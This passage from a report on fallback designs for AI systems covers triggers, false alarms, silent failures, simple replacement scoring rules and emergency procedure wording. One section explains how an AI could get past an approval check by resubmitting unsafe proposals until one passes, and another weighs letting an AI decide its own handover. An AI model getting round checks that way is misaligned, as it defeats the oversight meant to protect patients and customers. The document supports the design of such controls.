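This removes Sha's requirement for a verified baseline, but it relies more on the decision module. The module has to be correct and have an accurate model of the machine, and somebody has to supply the first safe plan. Engineers can model how an aircraft moves, but nobody has a comparable model of a hospital ward that could show within seconds whether an unfamiliar plan will hurt a patient. Without such a model, people have to check the fallback beforehand, and Sha's case for simplicity still applies.

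Hospitals could still use a stored plan. A clinician could approve and print the AI's waiting list each morning, so that staff have a checked list to work from in an outage. Staff would add new urgent cases by following the written rule.

### Triggers that people can see

A decision module reads speed and position directly. An organisation has to work with more varied signals, and different people see them. For a bank's fraud model, the main ones might be:

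| Trigger | Example | Who or what notices | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Customers' payment histories stop arriving | A program that counts incoming records | Minutes, before the model scores payments without them |
| Odd behaviour | The model clears twice as many payments as usual | A program or analyst comparing daily totals | Little, since some payments have already gone |
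| Approaching limit | The queue nears the most that staff can clear by 5 p.m. | The shift manager | Known, if someone has done the calculation |
| Human suspicion | Several customers report the same kind of fraud | Call-centre staff | Unknown, since the fault may be weeks old |

Missing inputs can go unnoticed because a model may fill a gap with a default value and return a normal-looking score. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a component report "unknown" or "degraded" when an input is missing or conditions no longer match its assumptions. A simple program can then act on that report.

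The person who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a recorded voice in the cockpit called out warnings while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The warnings were correct, but the student was unconscious and could not act on them. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling.

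A trigger should be separate from what it monitors, like the safety system in a process plant. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends that engineers check a Simplex system for shared power, processors and communications as well as shared sensors. Safety standards generally forbid a safety layer from using any output from unverified AI. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues argue that this rule can be too strict, because crude safety checks make a self-driving car stop more than it needs to. In their design, the check for obstacles can use the AI's lane detection, since neither function depends on the other. By the same reasoning, a bank's trigger could use an AI that reads scanned invoices, but not the fraud score the trigger is meant to check.

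### False alarms and late switches

Making a trigger more sensitive reduces late or missed switches to the fallback but causes more switches when nothing is wrong. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting an alarm for AI-controlled robots. When the alarm threshold changed after every attempt, the alarm interrupted 0.5% of successful attempts and caught 29% of failures. When the threshold changed only after successes, the alarm interrupted 8.2% of successful attempts and caught 94% of failures. Adjusting the threshold after failures as well as successes can cause the alarm to classify failures as normal. A bank that compares each week's figures with the previous week's runs the same risk if its model gets worse slowly.

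The best balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the AI is faulty, L the extra loss from leaving a faulty AI in charge, and N the cost of switching needlessly. Switching is worthwhile when

p > N ÷ (N + L)

If a needless switch to the fallback costs a bank £20,000 in delays and a day with a faulty model costs it £380,000, the bank should switch once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance of a fault, without waiting for proof.

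Sometimes it is better to leave the AI alone. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved a simulated robot's state at many points during each task, then restarted from those points to test the effect of intervening. Their figures for one set of tasks imply that stopping a failing attempt early saved time equivalent to about 0.09 resets, whereas interrupting a successful attempt lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore wiped out the savings from about 14 correct ones. The alarm would have produced a net saving only if it had interrupted no more than about 1% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.25%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt at step 168 of 220 did better than the alarm, although it was no clear improvement on never intervening.

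The robots could only run out of time, so a missed failure did little harm. In a hospital, L could be a death, and the same formula would justify many more false alarms. More generally, an alarm's value depends on the fallback it triggers. Only 14 of 66 failed attempts had any point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. When the robot could also run a short script in which it paused, let go of the object and backed away before trying again, the number rose to 34. Using this script instead of a full reset also cut the net loss from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. An organisation with too many false alarms can therefore make its fallback less disruptive instead of making its trigger less sensitive.

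The engineers behind the F-16 system gave even more weight to avoiding false alarms. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who keeps losing control of a safe aircraft to the system has a good reason to turn it off. The system has still been useful. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

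### Failures that trip no alarm

Ordinary software monitoring measures whether a system responds and how fast. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that catching a decline in the quality of an AI's answers requires additional monitoring.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents by how they came to light and found that 53% were silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the policy. The sample is small, and one researcher assembled it from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. It also excludes undiscovered failures,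 so the true share may well be higher.

Bajaj also cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI in the modern sense. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Auditors examined the accounts, but they assumed Horizon's output was correct. An auditor can detect a silent failure only by using another source of information, such as the cash in the till.

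Random checks are one practical trigger for the fallback. Suppose a model is normally wrong in 1% of cases and a hidden fault raises this to 10%. Each day, a supervisor re-examines 20 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the model's answers, and the fallback takes over if at least two were wrong. Without the fault, a false alarm occurs about one day in 60. Once the fault appears, the chance of catching it is 61% on the first day and 94% within three days. This method works poorly at a child-abuse hotline, where it may take months to learn whether closing a report was a mistake.

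Better analysis cannot always make up for missing information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a limit for any check that has to separate two situations requiring different actions:

risk of approving something unsafe + chance of blocking something useful + difference between the readings ≥ 1

The last term runs from 0, when the two situations produce identical readings, to 1, when the readings never overlap. If it is 0.1 and the organisation will accept a 5% risk, the check must block the useful action at least 85% of the time. Lowering that minimum requires a new measurement, because a better threshold cannot change it.

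### Letting the AI judge its own removal

One option is to let the AI decide when to hand over, because it often has the most information about a case. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small open models could follow an instruction to do this. The models choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Each list contained fifteen ordinary options and a fallback called "Other".

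The Paired Fallback Robustness test presents the same input four times. In two versions, the right category has its own option. In the other two it doesn't, so the correct choice is the fallback. The test also words the fallback rule in two equivalent ways, either as a list of the categories it covers or as a rule covering everything without its own option. A model passes only if it chooses correctly all four times. Across three datasets, pass rates ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%.

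Many of the errors were on inputs that the model could classify correctly. In a separate task, a model called Intern correctly classified 329 questions. On those questions, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the right answer was the fallback and the rule used the "everything else" wording. For example, it classified "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" as a question about distance, but when distance no longer had its own option, it chose mountains instead of the fallback.

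The researchers also tested something closer to a handover decision. They gave the models quality estimates for a fast answer and a slower, better one, along with the extra cost, and told them to defer whenever the improvement outweighed the cost. The cases came in pairs, and deferring was correct in only one case of each pair. None of the four models got both cases right in any pair, and two never deferred. When the researchers did the arithmetic for them, two of the models got every pair right.

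The test used small models that sorted questions, and one of them, Kev, did much better than the others. Larger models may follow such rules reliably, and the test did not examine whether a model would resist being switched off. But organisations can avoid the problem with little effort. When Intern only named the category and ordinary code applied the rule, the combination handled both assignments correctly for 65.8% of inputs, up from 21.0%. An AI can likewise report that data is missing or that its confidence is low, while a separate program or person compares the report with a written threshold. This does not help if the report is wrong, as when Cruise's software misread a collision, so the AI's report should never be the only trigger for the fallback.

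An AI can also get past an external check by trying repeatedly. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If the AI submits ten different unsafe proposals and carries out the first one to pass, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a check wrongly approves about 5% of bad proposals, the chance that it approves at least one in 50 tries is 92%. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because many systems routinely generate another proposal after a rejection. The calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent. If the check would make the same mistake every time, retrying does not increase the risk.

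Wan and colleagues recommend deciding which actions are permitted before the AI proposes anything, and limiting the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. For example, a bank could allow payments of up to £500 to existing payees instead of judging each proposed payment. The AI can then search the set freely, provided it cannot bypass the check. An organisation that has to judge proposals individually can limit the number of attempts. With three attempts, the 5% error rate rises to 14%. A third rejection can trigger the fallback.

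### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues added an automatic return to AI control. While the baseline controller runs the machine, the system records the AI's proposals without acting on them (*shadow mode*) and uses them to retrain the AI, penalizing any that would have been unsafe.

Returning control to the AI as soon as the danger has passed can make a system switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a bank switches to its written rule when more than 5% of customer records are missing, and back to the AI when the figure drops below 5%. Hourly readings of 4.8%, 5.1%, 4.9% and 5.2% would cause three changes of control in three hours, and each change could lose or duplicate work. If the bank returned to the AI only after the figure had stayed below 1% for two hours, the same readings would cause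 one change. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*.

Phan and colleagues used two versions of the gap. In simulations of an artificial pancreas, control returned to the AI only if a forecast showed that it would not soon trigger another switch. For a rover, control returned once the rover was a set distance inside the safe zone. The exact settings made little difference in their experiments. Jäger and colleagues discuss another method, a minimum *dwell time*, which requires whichever controller takes over to keep control for a set period. It should delay only the return to the AI, because a new danger may require an immediate switch to the fallback.

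There is a formula for how long a given gap will keep a system from switching again, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) warns that nobody has shown its assumptions hold for AI agents. An organisation would do better to choose a wide gap and widen it further if the system still switches too often.

Automatic return to the AI is suitable when a measurement can show that the fault is over, as with a broken data feed. If the AI was withdrawn because people lost trust in it, people have to decide whether to restore it, since normal readings do not show that anyone has found the fault.

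## How simple a replacement rule can be

Once the fallback is triggered, a few readable conditions replace the AI in sorting cases. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. A short rule is often nearly as accurate as an AI that worked from a table of facts about patients, borrowers or defendants, but it may be almost useless as a replacement for one that analysed X-rays or emails. An organisation can measure the loss in advance from its own records.

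### Three forms of rule

A *points score* gives each relevant condition a whole number of points and adds them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A simple replacement rule can add up a fixed number of points for each condition that holds. Hospitals use scores like this to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) combines breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness into a total between 0 and 20. NHS England requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use the 2017 version, NEWS2, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2) in healthcare settings improve patient outcomes*. An alert patient with normal blood pressure who breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen saturation of 95% (1 point), a pulse of 104 (1 point) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1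 point) scores 5, the usual threshold for an urgent review.

A *fast-and-frugal tree* asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and any of them can end the decision. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, give an example for patients with chest pain, whom a doctor can send to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a certain change (in the "ST segment")? If yes, coronary care. If no, ask question 2.
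2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If no, ordinary bed. If yes, ask question 3.
3. Is any other listed factor present, such as a previous heart attack? If yes, coronary care. If no, ordinary bed.

A rule that asks three yes-or-no questions in order, and can stop after each one, has four possible exits. A tree that treated every combination of answers separately would have eight. The order matters because an early answer can settle the decision whatever the later answers would have been. In a points score, by contrast, several mild signs can add up to as much as one serious sign.

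A *single threshold* compares one measurement with one number, as in "check any patient who breathes more than 24 times a minute". Hospitals sometimes use several thresholds together. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* describes one tool for maternity patients that triggers when any vital sign is outside its limits, and another that triggers on one markedly abnormal reading or two mildly abnormal ones.

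### Equal weights

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that choosing the right conditions for a points score matters more than deciding how many points each one gets. Dawes compared people's predictions with those of two kinds of formula, one with weights fitted to past cases and one that gave every fact the same weight. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

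| Prediction | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the people every time, and they beat the fitted weights in the two student studies. Fitting works poorly with little data because the weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggested that fitting needs at least 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. The study of grades had only nine students per fact, while the psychiatric study, where fitted weights clearly beat equal weights, had 78 patients per fact.

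Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated facts measured on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Getting the direction of a fact wrong does far more damage. The facts also need a common scale before they are added, and yes-or-no conditions already have one.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at and bad at combining it. He quotes earlier work in which the trick is to "decide what variables to look at and then know how to ...". In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

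Sometimes a rule needs only one fact. In another study, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, but Dawes chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

People sometimes stopped using a formula even though it performed well. A hospital in Ann Arbor dropped the fitted formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. Staff who use a fallback rule will also see it give silly answers, and they should know beforehand how often to expect them.

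### The bail rule

Dawes compared simple formulas with people and with the statistics of the 1970s. For a fallback, the more relevant comparison is with machine learning. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, made that comparison using a three-step method called *select, regress and round*:

1. Select a few facts, each time adding the one that most improves the prediction.
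2. Fit a regression, a standard statistical formula, to get a weight for each fact.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 3, and round them to whole numbers.

The method was tested on 21 public datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and heart disease. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Rules that used at most five facts averaged 0.87. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, averaged 0.92 using all the facts. The short rules put about one more pair in 20 in the wrong order than the random forest did, and were about as accurate as an ordinary regression that used all the facts.

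The method was also as accurate as one that searched for the best whole-number weights for up to six hours per rule. Both classified 86% of cases correctly on average, so an organisation can draft a good points score with ordinary statistical software.

Jung and colleagues then applied the method to bail. Their data covered 165,000 non-violent cases in a large American city, where judges decided whether to release defendants without bail while they awaited trial. Missing a court date was the outcome to avoid. A five-fact version gave defendants 3 points for unstable housing, which could have made things worse for poor people. After consulting the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only two facts:

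| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date scores 1 + 2 = 3 and is released, while a 24-year-old with the same record scores 4 and needs bail.

The researchers estimated that the rule would have released 79% of defendants, compared with 69% under the judges, and that the share missing court would have fallen from 13.3% to 13.0%. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest that used all 64 available facts. Part of the gain came from consistency, since some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half.

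Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have turned up in court. The researchers had to estimate this from similar defendants, and the judges may have noticed warning signs that were not in the file. As a check, they repeated the estimate separately for each judge. Some judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, so most of the outcomes were on record, and the estimates for these judges were still between about 12% and 14%. This makes a large error less likely but does not rule one out.

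### A heart-attack aid that came and went

In the mid-1980s, doctors in training at a 100-bed rural hospital sent 97 of 108 patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, but only 24 had had a heart attack. In November 1987, Lee Green presented these figures to their department, along with a formula that turns seven facts into a probability of acute heart disease. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports the year-long trial that followed, in which the doctors had pocket cards listing the probabilities only in alternate weeks.

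Having the card made no detectable difference. The doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the card and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without it. Both figures were far below the original 90%, but the rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial. It was 64% in the six months after. In interviews, the doctors could not recall the probabilities on the card but accurately remembered the facts behind them.

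Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had learned which facts to look at and no longer needed the calculation. They worked out how two simpler rules would have performed on their patients. One sent a patient to coronary care if more than two of the seven facts were present. The other was essentially the chest-pain tree above. Both would have done about as well as the formula and the doctors.

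Raab and Gigerenzer later wrote that the hospital used the tree and that the tree outperformed both the formula and the doctors. The 1997 article doesn't report that the hospital used it, and gives only the calculation done afterwards.

The trial was small, with 15 heart attacks during the year, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the card. The 90% and 56% figures were also more than two years apart, and the doctors in training had changed in between. The hospital's other physicians continued to use the unit at about the old rate, which is evidence against a general change in practice. Hagen (1997) pointed out in an accompanying editorial, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, that the doctors had also received informal feedback for months. If Green and Mehr's explanation is right, an organisation that teaches staff the most important facts while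 the AI is still running may lose less when the AI is no longer available.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research in which military officers who learned fast-and-frugal rules made decisions as accurately as officers who learned more complex methods.

### Paper scores against commercial models

A much larger comparison, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), tested six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Three of the scores were commercial AI products, and the other three, including NEWS, were simple enough to work out on paper. The table compares NEWS at a threshold of 5 with the AI products at settings chosen to match it.

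| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (AI) | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS (paper) | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |

A hospital that replaced eCART with NEWS at this threshold would catch as many deteriorating patients but have to respond to alerts in 56% more stays. At a higher threshold, with fewer alerts, NEWS missed 1,473 deteriorations that eCART would have caught, and its median warning time was 8 hours instead of 11. A hospital that replaced the Epic index with NEWS would have caught more patients with fewer alerts at the threshold in the table.

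One author was affiliated with AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, and several also worked on *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), which describes how it was built. These ties would tend to bias the results toward eCART, so they do not explain why NEWS, a paper score, did so well. The comparison between NEWS and the Epic index is less settled. Edelson and colleagues cite three other studies of the Epic index, and in two of them it appeared to outperform NEWS, though the studies defined deterioration differently.

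The researchers attribute eCART's lead partly to its dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. Two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours. A nurse could read both off a paper chart, so a hospital could test whether adding them improves its score. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 also leaves out age and frailty, which staff can judge without a computer.

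### Where simple rules lose badly

In recent comparisons, some simple rules performed almost as well as more complex models, and others performed much worse. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), a four-item points score for predicting trouble with credit reached an AUC of 0.8413, against 0.8415 for a regression with eight items. A two-item score reached 0.8362, but a decision tree reached only 0.7656. A tree sorts people into a few groups and cannot rank people within a group, so it is a poor choice when staff need an ordered list.

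*XNNTab* (2025) compared ordinary regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on seven datasets. It measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally. Regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716 on one dataset, but 0.358 and 0.974 on another. A points score is usually a regression with rounded weights, so it would probably have done badly on the second dataset too.

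Adding points fails when the meaning of one fact depends on another. Suppose a payment of over £20,000 is routine for a company but suspicious for a student. Any number of points for that payment will be wrong for one of them, but a decision tree can check the type of account first. On the dataset where regression scored 0.358, a decision tree scored 0.932. But on a third dataset, regression scored 0.224, a tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638, so neither readable method came close to XGBoost. The trees may also have had far more branches than anyone could follow on a card.

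Better design methods can help a little in keeping rules simple. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) used machine learning to build scores that people can calculate by hand. These scores allow for effects that do not rise or fall steadily, such as a risk that is high at both very low and very high temperatures. Across 12 datasets, they were about as accurate as scores from AutoScore, an established method, and on classification tasks they needed 60% fewer rules on average.

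When an AI system reads images or free text, the fallback usually still has to be a weaker model or a person instead of a written rule. Jung and colleagues excluded tasks whose inputs were individual pixels, because no person could apply a rule to them. Some hospital models, such as the one in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), combine clinical notes with vital signs. A score worked out on paper can use a note only after someone has turned it into a condition such as "the nurse is worried". For scans, a written rule can at most set the order in which a radiologist reads them.

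### Deriving the rule

The designer begins with facts that will still be available without the AI. A nurse can still count breaths when the network is down, but a "risk category" in the patient's record may come from the AI itself. The people who do the work are good at suggesting which facts to consider, for the reason Dawes gave.

Next come the weights. With fewer than about 15 past cases per condition, equal points are a sensible choice. With more, the designer can fit a regression and round the results. In this invented example for a hospital ward, the largest fitted weight is 1.9, so the designer multiplies each weight by 3 ÷ 1.9 and rounds it:

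| Condition | Fitted weight | Rescaled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing more than 24 times a minute | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Newly confused | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Needs extra oxygen | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Pulse above 110 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |

The designer then tests the rule on past patients whose outcomes are known and whose records the designer did not use to set the weights. A rule that agreed perfectly with the AI's old outputs would repeat all the AI's mistakes, so agreement with those outputs is a worse test, even though they are plentiful and tidy. Dawes reviewed similar evidence about human judges. In the study of student grades, formulas fitted to the judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, while equal weights, which ignored the judges' opinions about importance, reached 0.60.

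Known outcomes can also mislead. If the AI flagged a patient and a nurse treated her in time, the record shows that she never deteriorated, so a rule that flags her will seem to have raised a false alarm. Records from before the hospital adopted the AI, or from wards that never used it, avoid this problem. Edelson and colleagues had the same difficulty because staff could see two of the commercial scores during the study, but they were reassured that the results looked similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts.

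The test also needs enough bad outcomes. If a rule catches 13 of 20 deteriorating patients, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. A hospital should therefore pool data from several years or wards before relying on a small difference between two rules.

### Setting the threshold to the staff available

*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) observes that researchers have paid more attention to risk predictions than to how hospitals should act on them. The threshold in a fallback rule should depend largely on how many people are available to respond.

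Suppose that an invented ward has 400 patients over some period, 20 of whom will deteriorate, and that its nurses have time for 90 extra checks. Past records show how the AI and the points score above would perform:

| Method | Patients flagged | Caught | Missed | Checks per patient caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 16 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Rule, 4 points or more | 80 | 13 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Rule, 3 points or more | 130 | 16 | 4 | 8.1 |

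These figures are made up but not unusual. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* cites a study which found that NEWS2, at its threshold of 5, requires about 8.2 evaluations per serious event.

The ward should use the threshold of 4, which catches 13 of the patients who deteriorate and leaves ten of the 90 checks to spare. The lower threshold flags 16 of these patients, as many as the AI, but it flags 130 patients in total, so the nurses could not get to 40 of them. If the nurses worked through the flags in no particular order, they would catch about 90 ÷ 130 × 16 = 11 of the patients who deteriorate.

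Without the AI, the ward therefore does 20 more checks and misses three more patients. This is still much better than no rule, since 90 checks on randomly chosen patients would catch only four or five. The ward could catch 16 again by finding staff for 40 more checks. Managers can work out what those checks would cost before anything fails and decide whether catching the three patients is worth it. Further checks would bring diminishing returns, since lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 adds 50 checks and finds three more patients, or about 17 checks for each.

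The ten spare checks should go to patients with exactly 3 points. Three of these 50 patients will deteriorate, so ten random checks would find 0.6 of them on average. The nurses can probably do better than random. Under this scoring, a patient whose only sign is new confusion scores 3 and gets no automatic check. An experienced nurse who read the rule might well object to that. The ward could give those patients the spare checks first. If there are more than ten of them, it can test whether confusion should score 4 points.

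## Wording a rule that people can follow under pressure

A nurse who needs the points score may be reading the card for the first time, at night, while somebody asks her a question. If she misreads a line or picks up the wrong card, the rule's accuracy on past records is of little use. Nuclear plants and airlines learnt about this problem from accidents in which people had a written procedure but either did not use it or ran out of time to finish it.

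### From diagnosis to symptoms

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. They concluded that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the reactor's core melted.

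Emergency procedures at the time were mostly *event-oriented*. Operators had to identify the event, such as a broken pipe, before they could open the procedure for it. An operator who misdiagnosed the event could follow every step correctly and still make matters worse.

After the accident, the industry moved to *symptom-based* procedures, which start from instrument readings. Within days, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told operators of similar reactors not to rely on the pressuriser level alone. One condition that allowed them to stop the emergency pumps was cooling water at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators can check this from temperature and pressure readings and a table of boiling points, without knowing where the water is going.

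A bank could make the mistake of writing separate instructions for a fraud model that has drifted and a data feed that has failed. An analyst would then have to find out what was wrong before knowing which instruction to follow. The rule "If no scores have arrived for ten minutes, hold first payments over £5,000" works equally well whether a server has crashed, a cable has been cut or a contract has been cancelled.

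Symptoms can mislead too. In the Iberian blackout, load shedding responded to low frequency when the underlying problem was high voltage. Nuclear operators guard against this by repeatedly checking a few vital functions, such as core cooling, while they work through a procedure. If a vital function is failing, they switch to the procedure for restoring it. The bank's analysts could count the held payments every hour and ring a manager if the number was still rising after two hours.

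### Writing, verification and validation

NUREG-0899, the NRC's 1982 guidance, describes how plants should produce these procedures. Engineers first prepare technical guidelines, which cover what operators need to do and why. The plant also prepares a writer's guide, with rules for wording and layout, so that procedures by different writers look alike. Writers then use both documents to draft the procedures.

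In the next step, *verification*, reviewers check that the procedure is technically accurate and follows the writer's guide. They also compare it with the control room, because a correct instruction is useless if it calls a gauge by a name that is not on the panel.

*Validation* tests whether trained operators can use the procedure to manage an emergency. They might talk through a scenario at a table, walk through the steps in the control room, or carry them out in a simulator. For a hospital card, verification would include ringing every number on it, while validation might reveal that the nurse has to leave the patient to reach the telephone.

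A process like this did not guarantee good procedures. In 1989, the NRC reported that inspections at 29 nuclear plants had still found many problems. Most came from weaknesses in the writer's guides, in how plants produced and checked the procedures, and in training. An organisation that copies the nuclear method therefore needs to carry out the tests as well as file the documents.

### The lines on the page

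Each line should contain one action. "Check the queue and call the supervisor if it is long" combines checking, judging and calling, and someone interrupted halfway may not remember which parts are done. The condition should also come before the action, because a hurried reader of "Call the supervisor if the queue exceeds 200" may start dialling before reaching the condition.

Many American nuclear plants print their emergency procedures in two columns, with the action and its expected result on the left and what to do if that result does not appear on the right. A bank could use the same layout:

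| Action and expected result | If this does not happen |
|---|---|
| Ring the payments supervisor on 4120. The supervisor answers within two minutes. | Ring the duty manager on 4100. |
| Set first payments over £5,000 to "hold". The held count rises within ten minutes. | Stop all first payments. |
| Count the held payments each hour. The count stays below 200. | Ring the duty manager and ask for more analysts. |

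Without the right-hand column, an analyst whose supervisor does not answer has to decide whether to wait, try again or move on. The page also needs a line about when to stop using it, such as "Stop when the supervisor confirms that scoring is back". Otherwise one shift may keep holding payments after another has returned to the AI.

### US Airways 1549

The order of steps matters most when people may not finish them. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

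The first officer had started the airline's checklist for failure of both engines. It was three pages long, and Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet, according to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, an account of the accident. From that height, a crew has time to try restarting the engines before preparing to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214* records that this crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 and none of Parts 2 and 3. At roughly 20 seconds a step, Part 1 would have taken about five minutes.

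In *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the checklist did not fully apply to the accident but was the most suitable one in the crew's handbook. It concluded that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist designed for low altitude, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to write one.

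Airbus had made a reasonable assumption about altitude, but a crew at 2,800 feet needed a different page. Whoever writes a fallback rule can print its assumption at the top and direct people in other circumstances to the instructions they need. For the bank, the first line might be "If it is after 2 p.m., start at line 6", and line 6 would be the instruction to release the payroll before anything else. The writer can choose the cut-off by timing someone working through the whole page.

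### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had a suitable procedure but never called for it. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and within about ten seconds both pilots in the cockpit had remarked on the loss of speed readings. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board, according to the French air-accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012).

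Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed began with actions that pilots had to know by heart. They were to switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director, which displays bars that guide the pilot's steering. Then they set a nose-up angle, or pitch, and a thrust:

| Where the aircraft is | Pitch | Thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off, before the usual reduction in thrust | 15° | Maximum |
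| After that reduction, below 10,000 feet | 10° | Climb |
| Above 10,000 feet | 5° | Climb |

These settings keep the aircraft safe long enough for the pilot to find more exact values in the handbook. A pilot can apply them without an airspeed reading and without knowing what is wrong with the sensors.

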